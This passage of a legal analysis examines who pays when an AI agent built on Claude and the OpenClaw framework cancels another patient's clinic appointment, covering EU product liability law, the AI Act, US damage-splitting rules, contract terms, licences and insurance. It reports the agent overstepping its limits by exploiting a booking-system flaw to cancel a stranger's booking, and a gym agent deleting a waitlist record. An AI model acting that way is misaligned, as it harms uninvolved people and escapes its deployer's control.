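An American court could reject the patient's product claims because Claude is a service and OpenClaw is free. In Europe, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the new Product Liability Directive, addresses both points. It treats a hosted model as a product and excludes open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. It replaces a 1985 directive but keeps the basic rule that manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products. Member states must write the directive into their own laws, so the patient would sue under, say, Hungarian or German law. Article 3 stops those laws from being stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it leaves states a choice.

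### Software as a product

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, software counts however it is supplied, whether on the user's device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights by themselves.) Anthropic therefore can't avoid the rules on the ground that Claude never leaves its servers.

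Information is still not a product, and recital 13 gives e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. This won't help Anthropic much, because Claude's command took effect without anyone reading it. A developer of downloadable weights has a slightly better argument, because a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and recital 13 mentions AI systems but not bare models. But the weights determine everything the agent writes, so a court would probably treat them as software.

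A product is defective under Article 7(1) if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design, as she would in many American states. Under Article 7(2), courts must consider, among other things, foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, according to recital 31, so neither Anthropic's system card nor OpenClaw's security page would be a complete defence. Article 7(3) favours defendants, because the existence of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. This weakens any argument from Steinberger's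 remark that newer models usually reject such behaviour.

### Component makers and their defence

Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in the product and in any component integrated or connected within the manufacturer's control. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The patient doesn't have to show that the component's manufacturer took part in designing the combination. Under the American rule, showing this is the hard part of a claim against the supplier of a component that wasn't itself defective.

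Much depends on whether the manufacturer controls an integration, meaning that it carries it out, authorises it or consents to it (Article 4(5)). Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. The maker of a framework whose set-up wizard offers a menu of model providers therefore probably does not control the integration, but a company that sells an agent with a model already connected does.

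Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to the design of that product or to instructions from its manufacturer. Suppose a company orders a version of Claude that never asks for confirmation, because the company's own software is supposed to ask, but then leaves that step out. Anthropic could try to prove that the defect is attributable to the company's design and instructions. The company would remain liable to the patient.

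When a manufacturer is outside the EU, as Anthropic's American parent company is, Article 8(1)(c) also lets the victim sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

### The exemption for open-source software

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Under Recital 14, contributing code or publishing it on an open repository does not in itself put a product on the market. Supply by a non-profit organisation is also non-commercial in principle. OpenClaw's foundation would rely on that sentence of the recital, and nothing in the recital suggests that donations from OpenAI would by themselves make the foundation's supply commercial.

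The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges a price, or if it takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything except improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A free framework that collects user data to study which features people like could therefore lose the exemption.

A start-up that gives away its framework to attract customers for paid hosting is in a worse position than the foundation. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a business, and recital 26 gives a sponsoring campaign as an example. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who is about to release his own app in Austria, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption, but he is not certain.

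Under Recital 15, a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that code, but the volunteer cannot.

### Joint liability and recourse

If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect everything from whichever is easiest to sue. The company that pays can then seek recourse, a contribution from the others, under national law (Article 14). Article 12(2) lets a small software company, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, sign a contract in advance in which the manufacturer using its software waives recourse against it. Such a contract does not affect the patient's claim.

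Article 13(1) matters more in the clinic case because it means that a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. If Claude was defective, Anthropic would owe the patient the full sum even if it proved that the deployer was careless and that OpenClaw's defaults were reckless. It also couldn't recover anything from OpenClaw's contributors under Article 14, which covers only parties that are liable under the directive. Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting what the victim can claim.

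### Evidence and presumptions

Many European courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's files than American courts do. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form. Recital 42 includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds, so Anthropic might have to produce a readable summary of its test results instead of raw logs.

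This disclosure duty falls on the defendant. The deployer has the transcript but may not be a defendant in the product claim, and Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The patient also has to know whom to sue before she can use Article 9. She has some time to find out, because the three-year limit in Article 16 starts only when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company.

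She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes several presumptions available. A court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. Anthropic would say that Claude is supposed to be able to cancel appointments, so a wrong cancellation is not an obvious malfunction in that sense. That argument is reasonable, because the same command would have been correct if the booking had been the deployer's own.

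Article 10(4) fits better. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and would spare her from explaining how the AI system works. Suppose experts estimated a 60% chance (an invented figure) that she would have kept her appointment if Claude had not had the defect. A national court that normally requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim, but under Article 10(4) it could presume the link unless Anthropic rebutted it. A 35% chance, as in the earlier example of the approval prompt, would presumably still not be "likely".

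### Modified products and retrained models

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into commercial use, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product (Article 8(2)). Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and increases the danger. A company that removes the refusals from an open model and sells the result would often meet that test. It can avoid liability only for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

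The original developer would then argue that the defect appeared after release, which is a defence under Article 11(1)(c). That defence is not available where the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and "control" includes authorising or consenting to a modification. An open licence permits everyone to modify the software, so a literal reading would make the developer of open weights liable for defects introduced by anyone's substantial modifications. A general copyright permission probably doesn't count as consent to a particular dangerous change, consistent with the narrow view of consent in recital 18, but no court has decided the point.

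Under the same definition, a manufacturer also keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. It can be liable if it doesn't supply updates needed to keep the product safe. If Meta learned of a dangerous tendency in one of its open models and didn't publish a corrected version, the patient could argue that the model was still within Meta's control. Recital 51 protects the manufacturer when it has supplied a security update and the owner hasn't installed it.

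### Which losses count

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

The patient in the clinic case qualifies because the delay damaged her health. She can recover medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. She would get nothing under the directive if the delay had cost her only a day's pay, but she might have a claim if it had left her with a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

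The gym member has no injury and no damaged property, and a claim under the new category of data should also fail. The agent did delete a record with the member's place in it, but the gym kept that record in its database and used it for its business, and recital 22 rules out data with any professional use. If an agent instead erased a stranger's only copy of her family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them, whereas an American court might first have to decide whether photographs on a disk are property.

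The same limit matters for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers with the losses their AI agents cause. It contrasts this with the directive's rule for companies that sell an agent under their own brand. These companies are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

### The start date and the national laws

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Article 2(1) originally read "after 9 December 2026", which excluded the day itself, but a correction changed this to after 8 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Under Article 21, the 1985 directive still governs older products.

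The old law therefore still covers the real gym incident and any clinic case with the same software. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Andrew's version of OpenClaw was in use by April. An injury in 2027 could still fall under the 1985 rules if the model version that caused it was already on the European market. The market date is harder to settle for a hosted model, because the provider would say that it placed the version on the market once, on release day, while a patient might argue that each new customer's access is a separate supply. A substantial modification also resets that date, and recital 40 includes modifications through updates. From here on, the clinic case assumes a model released after the start date.

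| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared by late summer 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by late summer 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

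The table follows Reed Smith's survey except for Germany, whose parliament passed its law on 8 October. According to Januschewsky, the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria has since published a draft, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament. The Dutch bill was still before the lower house on 3 September, when the government answered the house's questions in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). Other states may also have advanced their legislation since the summer.

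If a country hasn't transposed the directive into national law by the deadline, a patient there can't enforce it directly against another private party under EU law. Her court must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, and she may have a claim against the state for the delay.

National versions of the directive also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumptions easier to obtain, although the directive may not permit this. Finland will also continue to bar manufacturers from arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Germany keeps that defence for software, and a model provider sued there would try to use it.

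### Three ways to assemble the agent

The same injury can produce different defendants depending on who put the agent together.

| The agent | Framework's authors | Company selling the agent | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's framework and hosted model, assembled by a consumer | Exempt | None | Liable if the model itself is defective |
| Same framework inside a company's paid product | Exempt | Liable for the whole product | Liable if the model is a defective component, with the design defence |
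| Commercial framework with downloadable weights | Liable for the framework, and for the weights if it supplied or authorised them | Usually the framework's author | Liable if it released defective weights as part of a business |

*A consumer's own assembly.* In the clinic case described so far, OpenClaw's developers are exempt. The deployer might be a manufacturer, since Article 4(10) includes people who make a product for their own use, but a private person who neither markets the agent nor uses it commercially has a complete defence under Article 11(1)(a). A hospital that assembles the same free parts for its reception desk has no such defence, because its first use of the agent in the course of its activity could count as putting a product into service. The private deployer's patient can bring a product claim against Anthropic, but only a claim under national fault law against the deployer.

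*A company's paid product.* This is by far the best of the three arrangements for a victim. Suppose a firm sells a booking assistant for €15 a month, built from OpenClaw and a hosted Claude model. The patient can sue the firm for any defect in Claude and for the missing approval prompt, even though volunteers wrote the code that lacks it. She can also sue Anthropic if Claude was a defective component. As long as the firm can pay, it matters little to her whether Anthropic succeeds in blaming the firm's design.

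*Downloadable weights.* A company that ships its own framework with an open model to run on the customer's computer is liable for both, because it integrated the model itself. If it only lets customers load a model of their choice, it is liable for the framework, though a court can still consider how the framework behaves with the models people are likely to use. The model's developer may also be liable if it released the weights in the course of a business. A university that publishes a research model would normally be exempt, while Meta would have to argue that releasing an open model has nothing to do with its commercial activity. If a customer retrains the weights privately, the developer may have a defence and the customer is not a commercial manufacturer, so the framework company could be the only one left to sue.

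### Whether the exemption leaves anyone to sue

When the consumer assembles the agent, Anthropic is the only producer of its parts whom the directive covers. Anthropic would like to use the component maker's defence by attributing the injury to OpenClaw's design. If that worked, the patient would have no product claim against anyone in the agent's chain, because the party responsible for the design is exempt.

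The text of the directive supports the opposite conclusion. The design defence in Article 11(1)(f) protects a component's manufacturer only if the component was integrated within the control of the finished product's manufacturer. Here a consumer connected Claude to OpenClaw, and offering him a menu of models probably did not put the connection within OpenClaw's control. Under the last sentence of recital 36, when a component is integrated outside that control, the victim should be able to claim from the component's manufacturer, provided the component is itself a product, as a hosted model is. Anthropic would then be an ordinary manufacturer under Article 8(1)(a), without the design defence.

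Anthropic would have a better defence against a patient injured by a professional's product than against one injured by an amateur's. Anthropic could object that this is perverse, but the difference makes sense from the victim's side, because the professional still pays when the defence succeeds. A court also seems unlikely to extend the defence by analogy, since the EU's Court of Justice read the old directive's list of defences strictly in *Veedfald* (2001).

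The gap can also arise because the patient must prove that Claude was defective. Suppose Claude had asked for permission to cancel and a bug in OpenClaw had returned an approval that the deployer never gave. Claude would have done what could be expected of it, and the exempt framework would be the only defective part of the agent. In the clinic case, however, Claude itself chose to test the command on a stranger's booking. Anthropic also knew that people ran its models in frameworks like this one, and Article 7(2)(d) makes that foreseeable combination relevant to whether Claude was safe enough.

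The patient could also sue the maker of the clinic's booking system, who is easy to overlook when the argument is about the model and the framework. The booking system is software too, and its maker supplies it commercially. According to Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and people can reasonably expect a medical booking system not to let one patient delete another's appointment. The fact that somebody else's agent exploited the flaw does not reduce the maker's liability under Article 13(1). The system's missing check is also far easier to prove than a tendency in Claude's training, so she might well sue this company first.

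### The AI Act's duties along the chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and supply AI, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency. Article 25 determines who has those duties when several companies are involved in a system. A company becomes the provider, with all a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Suppliers of tools and components must agree in writing with the high-risk provider on the information and technical access it needs. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from this requirement,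 but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

A man's AI assistant that looks for an earlier appointment is very unlikely to be high-risk, so Article 25 would not help the patient. It would matter if a clinic bought OpenClaw-based software to decide which emergency patients to see first.

Article 53 is broader. It requires providers of general-purpose models such as Claude to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, so that those companies understand what it can and can't do. Providers of models with openly published weights are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company selling a booking assistant could ask Anthropic for this documentation, but the consumer in the clinic case could not, because he is not a provider of AI systems.

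These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties, including Article 25, were originally due in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

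A breach of the AI Act can help a victim bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires, and courts presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Recital 46 extends this presumption to products that lack the logging the law demands. If a hospital's high-risk triage agent kept no logs or gave staff no way to override it, an injured patient could prove the breach, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the product was safe anyway. A failure to pass on documentation under Article 53 gives a victim weaker support. Anthropic would argue that this duty exists to inform other companies and isn't a product safety requirement, but a court could still treat the missing information as relevant to whether the model was safe to build on.

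### What national fault law has to cover

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

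Each country's own law governs the claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. These include any claim against the deployer, a negligence claim against a volunteer or foundation, and every claim for purely financial loss. Articles 2(4) and 6(3) expressly preserve such national claims, but the patient can't use the directive's help when she brings one. If she sues the deployer for giving a careless instruction, she has to rely on national rules to obtain his transcript and to prove that a better instruction would have saved her appointment.

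National fault rules differ widely. France's civil code makes people liable for any damage their fault causes, so the gym member could at least argue for compensation from Andrew, although the sum would be tiny. Germany's general rule protects listed interests such as life, health and property. A place on a waitlist isn't among them, so the gym member would have to show that Andrew broke a protective statute or caused the loss deliberately.

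Some members of the European Parliament want to bring AI liability rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. The centrist groups that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to revive the rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

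## Splitting the damages, and shifting them by contract

Under the European directive, the patient can collect her whole loss from any company liable under it. In the United States, what she can collect from each defendant depends on state law and on how the jury divides the fault. A jury that finds several parties responsible usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, adding up to 100%. A careless victim is assigned a percentage too, which reduces her award, but this patient did nothing wrong.

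Jurors normally compare how careless each party was and how directly its conduct caused the injury. Two juries could easily divide the fault in the clinic case differently. To keep the sums simple, this example leaves out the clinic and its software supplier. Suppose one jury values the patient's loss at $1,000,000 and puts 30% of the fault on Anthropic, 40% on OpenClaw's builder and 30% on the deployer. Suppose also that the builder is a volunteer with no savings or insurance. He is then *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay what the court awards.

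### Who covers the builder's share

*Joint and several liability* works as it does under the directive, so the patient would collect the full $1,000,000 from Anthropic. Anthropic would then claim *contribution*, a payment from others liable for the same injury. It would recover $300,000 from the deployer but nothing on its $400,000 claim against the builder, so it would bear $700,000, more than twice its own share.

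Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. The patient gets $300,000 from Anthropic and $300,000 from the deployer, and nobody makes up the other $400,000.

If the victim can't collect one party's share, some states reallocate it among the other parties at fault. Anthropic and the deployer are equally at fault, so each would pay half of the builder's $400,000 on top of its own $300,000, for a total of $500,000 each.

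Other states apply different rules to different kinds of loss. California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Suppose $600,000 of the award is for medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 is for pain and suffering. The patient can then collect $720,000 from Anthropic, which covers all her financial losses and 30% of the rest. Anthropic recovers $180,000 of that from the deployer, who also owes the patient $120,000 directly. She loses only the builder's $160,000 share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

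| Rule | Patient receives | Anthropic bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Several | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Several, with reallocation | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint for financial losses only | $840,000 | $540,000 | $300,000 |

Delaware and Massachusetts keep joint and several liability, while Florida abolished most of it in 2006. Connecticut reallocates financial losses in negligence cases if the victim asks within a year of the final judgment, but reallocation is more limited for pain and suffering. New York would reach the same result as California here, because a defendant with 50% of the fault or less is generally liable only for its own share of pain and suffering. When the American Law Institute restated this area of law in 2000, it found no majority rule and set out five alternatives.

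Contribution rules vary as well. Massachusetts divides damages equally among the liable parties, regardless of fault. A California appeals court held in 1983 that solvent parties should share an insolvent party's portion. Anthropic could use that ruling to recover $300,000 of the financial losses from the deployer instead of $180,000, so each would bear $420,000.

All these figures assume the deployer can pay, which is optimistic for a private individual. If he can't, Anthropic bears the full $1,000,000 under joint and several liability, and the patient gets only $300,000 under several liability.

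Defenders of joint liability argue that someone has to bear the builder's $400,000, and that it is fairer for any careless defendant to bear it than the patient. Opponents reply that a company with 5% of the fault can end up paying everyone's share because it is the only one with money. Reallocation partly answers that objection, but only when another party can pay. The builder's inability to pay also gives him less reason to be careful.

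### Absent parties, thresholds and settlements

In a state with several liability, Anthropic saves $10,000 for every percentage point of fault it shifts to someone else, whether or not that person can pay. Florida and Texas let a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to people who are not in the lawsuit. Anthropic would have good reason to name OpenClaw's contributors and the supplier of the clinic's booking software. If the jury assigned the supplier 20% of the fault and the patient hadn't sued it, she would lose that $200,000 too. She therefore needs to identify every plausible defendant before her time to sue runs out.

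In Texas, a defendant is generally liable only for its own share of the damages unless that share exceeds 50%, in which case it owes everything. No defendant in the example has a share that large, so the patient would get $600,000. But if the jury had assigned 51% of the fault to Anthropic, she could have collected the full $1,000,000 from it, compared with $500,000 at 50%. Jurors have no way of measuring fault precisely enough to tell 50% from 51%.

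California's rule also has an exception that favours victims of defective products. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), a state appeals court held that a bicycle company could not reduce the damages it owed for pain and suffering by blaming other companies in the bicycle's chain of distribution. If a firm sold a booking assistant containing a defective Claude model, a patient could use this precedent to collect full damages from either the firm or Anthropic. The precedent probably wouldn't help against a volunteer who supplied nothing commercially and is liable only for negligence.

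Settlements can shift the loss again. Suppose the builder borrows $50,000 and settles with the patient for that amount before trial. Many states subtract only the amount paid, so under joint liability the others would still owe $950,000, and they usually couldn't claim contribution from the builder if the settlement was made in good faith. Some states instead subtract the builder's whole share of the fault, so the patient would get $600,000 from the others plus the $50,000. She should know which rule applies before she accepts the settlement.

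### What Anthropic's terms change

After the court decides the patient's claim, contracts can move the loss between the defendants. The deployer accepted Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API keys. The version in force in November 2026 requires the customer to decide whether a person should review the model's output before anyone uses it, and makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". These terms help Anthropic argue that, between the two, the deployer was responsible for the missing approval.

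The terms also cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and they exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. It doesn't apply to *indemnities*, which are promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other side.

Anthropic indemnifies its customers only against claims that their paid use of the service or its output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't cover injuries. It also excludes intellectual property claims to the extent that they arise from combining the service with somebody else's technology, and every OpenClaw agent is such a combination.

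The customer's promise to Anthropic is broader. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies, and pay any resulting judgment. Anthropic would argue that the patient's claim relates to the deployer's request for an earlier appointment. It might also argue that cancelling a stranger's booking through a security hole broke its ban on compromising computer systems. The deployer would reply that his request was harmless and that Claude chose the method. California law governs the contract for American customers, and California courts generally require explicit wording before they make one side pay for the other's active negligence. These terms contain no such wording, so the deployer has the better argument.

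Suppose Anthropic has paid the patient under joint and several liability, and the deployer spent $600 on Claude over the past year. How much Anthropic can recover from the deployer depends on how a decision-maker reads the contract.

| Reading of the terms | Anthropic recovers from the deployer | Anthropic bears |
|---|---|---|
| They don't affect contribution | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| The cap limits contribution | $600 | $999,400 |
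| The indemnity covers the patient's claim | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

The middle row is awkward for Anthropic because the cap also protects its customers. Anthropic could argue that contribution arises from what both parties owe the patient, not from the contract. But if the patient had collected from a hospital that used Claude, the hospital would make the same argument against Anthropic, which would then rely on the cap. The last row matters only if the deployer has a million dollars.

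An arbitrator would probably decide this rather than the patient's jury, because the terms send disputes between Anthropic and its customers to private arbitration, in San Francisco for Americans and in Dublin for Europeans. The arbitrator might not accept the jury's percentages, particularly if the jury never had to compare the two parties' fault.

The terms are also an odd fit for a private user. They describe the services as "not for consumer use", but OpenClaw's wizard asks everyone who chooses Claude for an API key. If the deployer had connected through an ordinary Claude subscription, as people could before the April cut-off, Anthropic's consumer terms would have applied. Those terms also make users responsible for everything done under their accounts. According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors online terms, they limit Anthropic's liability to the larger of a year's fees or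 $100 and require users to indemnify the company for claims that arise from their breach of the terms. Consumers can sometimes challenge such clauses as unfair, especially in Europe.

Other providers have asked customers for more. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 had a similar 12-month cap, but the customer's indemnity also covered claims related to any application the customer built. A hospital that built a scheduling agent under those terms would have had to defend OpenAI against an injured patient's claim, even if the hospital had followed every policy.

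None of these clauses binds the patient. Anthropic has to pay her first and then look for reimbursement, so it bears the risk that its customer can't pay.

### What the open-source licences change

The MIT licence supplies the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the software authors' liability for any claim or damages connected with it. Unlike Anthropic's terms, it doesn't require the user to indemnify anybody.

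The licence protects the developer best against claims from users who are unhappy with the software. Claw Times, citing Business Insider, describes a man who spent more than eight hours setting up OpenClaw for confidential board documents and got invented figures and wrong calculations. He asked Steinberger to refund what he had spent on the model. Steinberger offered to refund what the man had paid for OpenClaw, which was $0. When a commenter on X pointed out that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damages, Steinberger cited the licence.

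The licence does not protect the builder from the patient's claim. It might protect the builder from more than the deployer's complaints about bad output. If the deployer pays the patient and then seeks contribution from the builder, the builder can argue that the licence covers this claim too, because it is connected with the software. The deployer could answer that he ran an installer script and never saw the licence, or that public policy limits waivers of liability for bodily injury. Some pending bills would void certain waivers.

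Anthropic is in a different position because it supplied a model to someone who used OpenClaw. It didn't take a copy of the framework for this purpose, so its claim for contribution doesn't depend on the licence. The builder's disclaimer may therefore bar a claim by his own user but not one by a large company like Anthropic, even though he has never charged its users.

Licences for downloadable models raise the same problem. The Apache 2.0 licence on Meta's Muse Glimmer also disclaims warranties and most liability. Anyone who redistributes the software and offers customers a warranty or an indemnity must do so only on their own behalf, and must protect the original contributors from any liability that promise creates. If a start-up sold support for Muse Glimmer and promised to cover injuries, it would have to defend Meta against claims based on that promise, but not against a patient's claim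 that Meta had trained the model carelessly.

### Why the framework builder is outside the indemnities

The contracts are between the parties that exchange money, and the builder receives none. Anthropic charges the deployer for each request, so it has his details and his agreement to its terms, and it can suspend him. The deployer downloads OpenClaw separately. The builder only has to write code that sends requests in Anthropic's published format, and he doesn't need Anthropic's permission for other people to run it.

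Some OpenClaw contributors presumably have their own Anthropic accounts for testing and have accepted the same terms. But a customer's indemnity covers only what that customer and his users do. The deployer's agent made the cancellation through the deployer's own account, so a contributor's indemnity doesn't cover it.

The builder therefore owes Anthropic no indemnity, but he also has no cap on what Anthropic can claim from him and no promise from anyone to pay his legal fees. If the jury's 40% fell on a foundation with assets, Anthropic could seek the full $400,000 in contribution, while the deployer might be able to rely on a contractual cap of $600.

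A company that packages the framework is easier to bring into the contracts. A firm that sells a booking assistant through its own Anthropic account is Anthropic's customer, and the people who use the assistant are the firm's users. The firm can negotiate with Anthropic over liability for injuries, charge its own customers for the risk and buy insurance. It could also promise to defend the foundation in exchange for faster security fixes, though the foundation would need to ask for that, because the MIT licence lets the firm take the code without promising anything.

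### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has described this uncertainty. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported, from a prospectus Reuters had seen, that the company expected that customers and users might bring claims over what rogue agents do. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it needs to sell shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

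Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on Reuters, gives the fullest account of that passage. Anthropic warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents. It also said that nobody has settled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, or when they legally bind the person who deployed it. Agents with deep access to customers' systems might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, much like what happened at the gym.

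The doubt about whether the caps are enforceable has a basis in the law of California, Anthropic's home state. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. That exception wouldn't cover ordinary carelessness, so the caps should usually hold against business customers. The doubt about whether the caps are adequate matters more for the clinic case, because the cap doesn't apply to the patient.

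The public filing also covers worse outcomes, including a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Companies have a strong reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The patient's lawyers could quote the passage to show that Anthropic foresaw harm from agents, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic thought Claude was defective or expected to lose such cases.

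The same legal uncertainty exists in government. According to Free Press Journal, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that responsibility falls on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result that nobody expected, and the deployer in the clinic case would probably quote that question. The FTC doesn't decide injury claims.

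### What insurance would pay

An insurer often pays the award. American homeowners' policies usually cover injuries that the policyholder carelessly causes to other people, commonly up to a limit between $100,000 and $500,000. The deployer might therefore be insured even if he never thought about AI. A $300,000 limit would cover his whole share in the example, but less than a third of what the patient could demand from him under joint liability. His insurer might dispute the claim, particularly if he was using the agent for work.

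A hospital would look first to its malpractice and general liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, including one that applies to bodily injury. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of policy covering companies and their directors. An insurer that adopts such wording could refuse to pay for the patient's injury even though it would have paid if a receptionist had cancelled her appointment by mistake.

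Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mainly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI contributed to it. But most policies require a security event such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event. Insurers are also discussing exclusions for cases where a single model fails at many companies at once.

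Cyber insurance matters less to the patient than this debate suggests, because it mainly covers losses such as ransomware, lost business and repairs to computer systems, and commonly excludes bodily injury. It would matter more to a clinic that had to rebuild its appointment records. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance specifically for AI, but Claims Journal describes it as covering underperforming models, false output and intellectual property claims. A firm selling a medical booking assistant would have to check whether such insurance covers injuries to third parties.

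In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li of the insurer Amerisure writes that the risk is hard to price because records of what agents did are thin and their behaviour varies from one run to the next. Li sorts invented examples into existing kinds of insurance. Leaked passwords are a cyber loss, while a settlement offer sent to the wrong person falls under errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes. Li also thinks there is no serious dispute that an agent's actions are attributed to its owner. That is too confident for the clinic case, where an American court would more likely ask whether the deployer himself was careless.

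The largest providers have a different problem: the size of their possible losses. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although sources disputed the figure. That would pay 300 judgments of $1,000,000. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one injury per 100,000 booking tasks, 30 million tasks would exhaust the cover, and agents could complete that many quickly if booking became a common use. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves.

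Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance also didn't pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which is consistent with the exception to the cap in Anthropic's published terms. One injured patient would not threaten a company of that size, but a tendency in every copy of a model could injure many patients before anyone notices.

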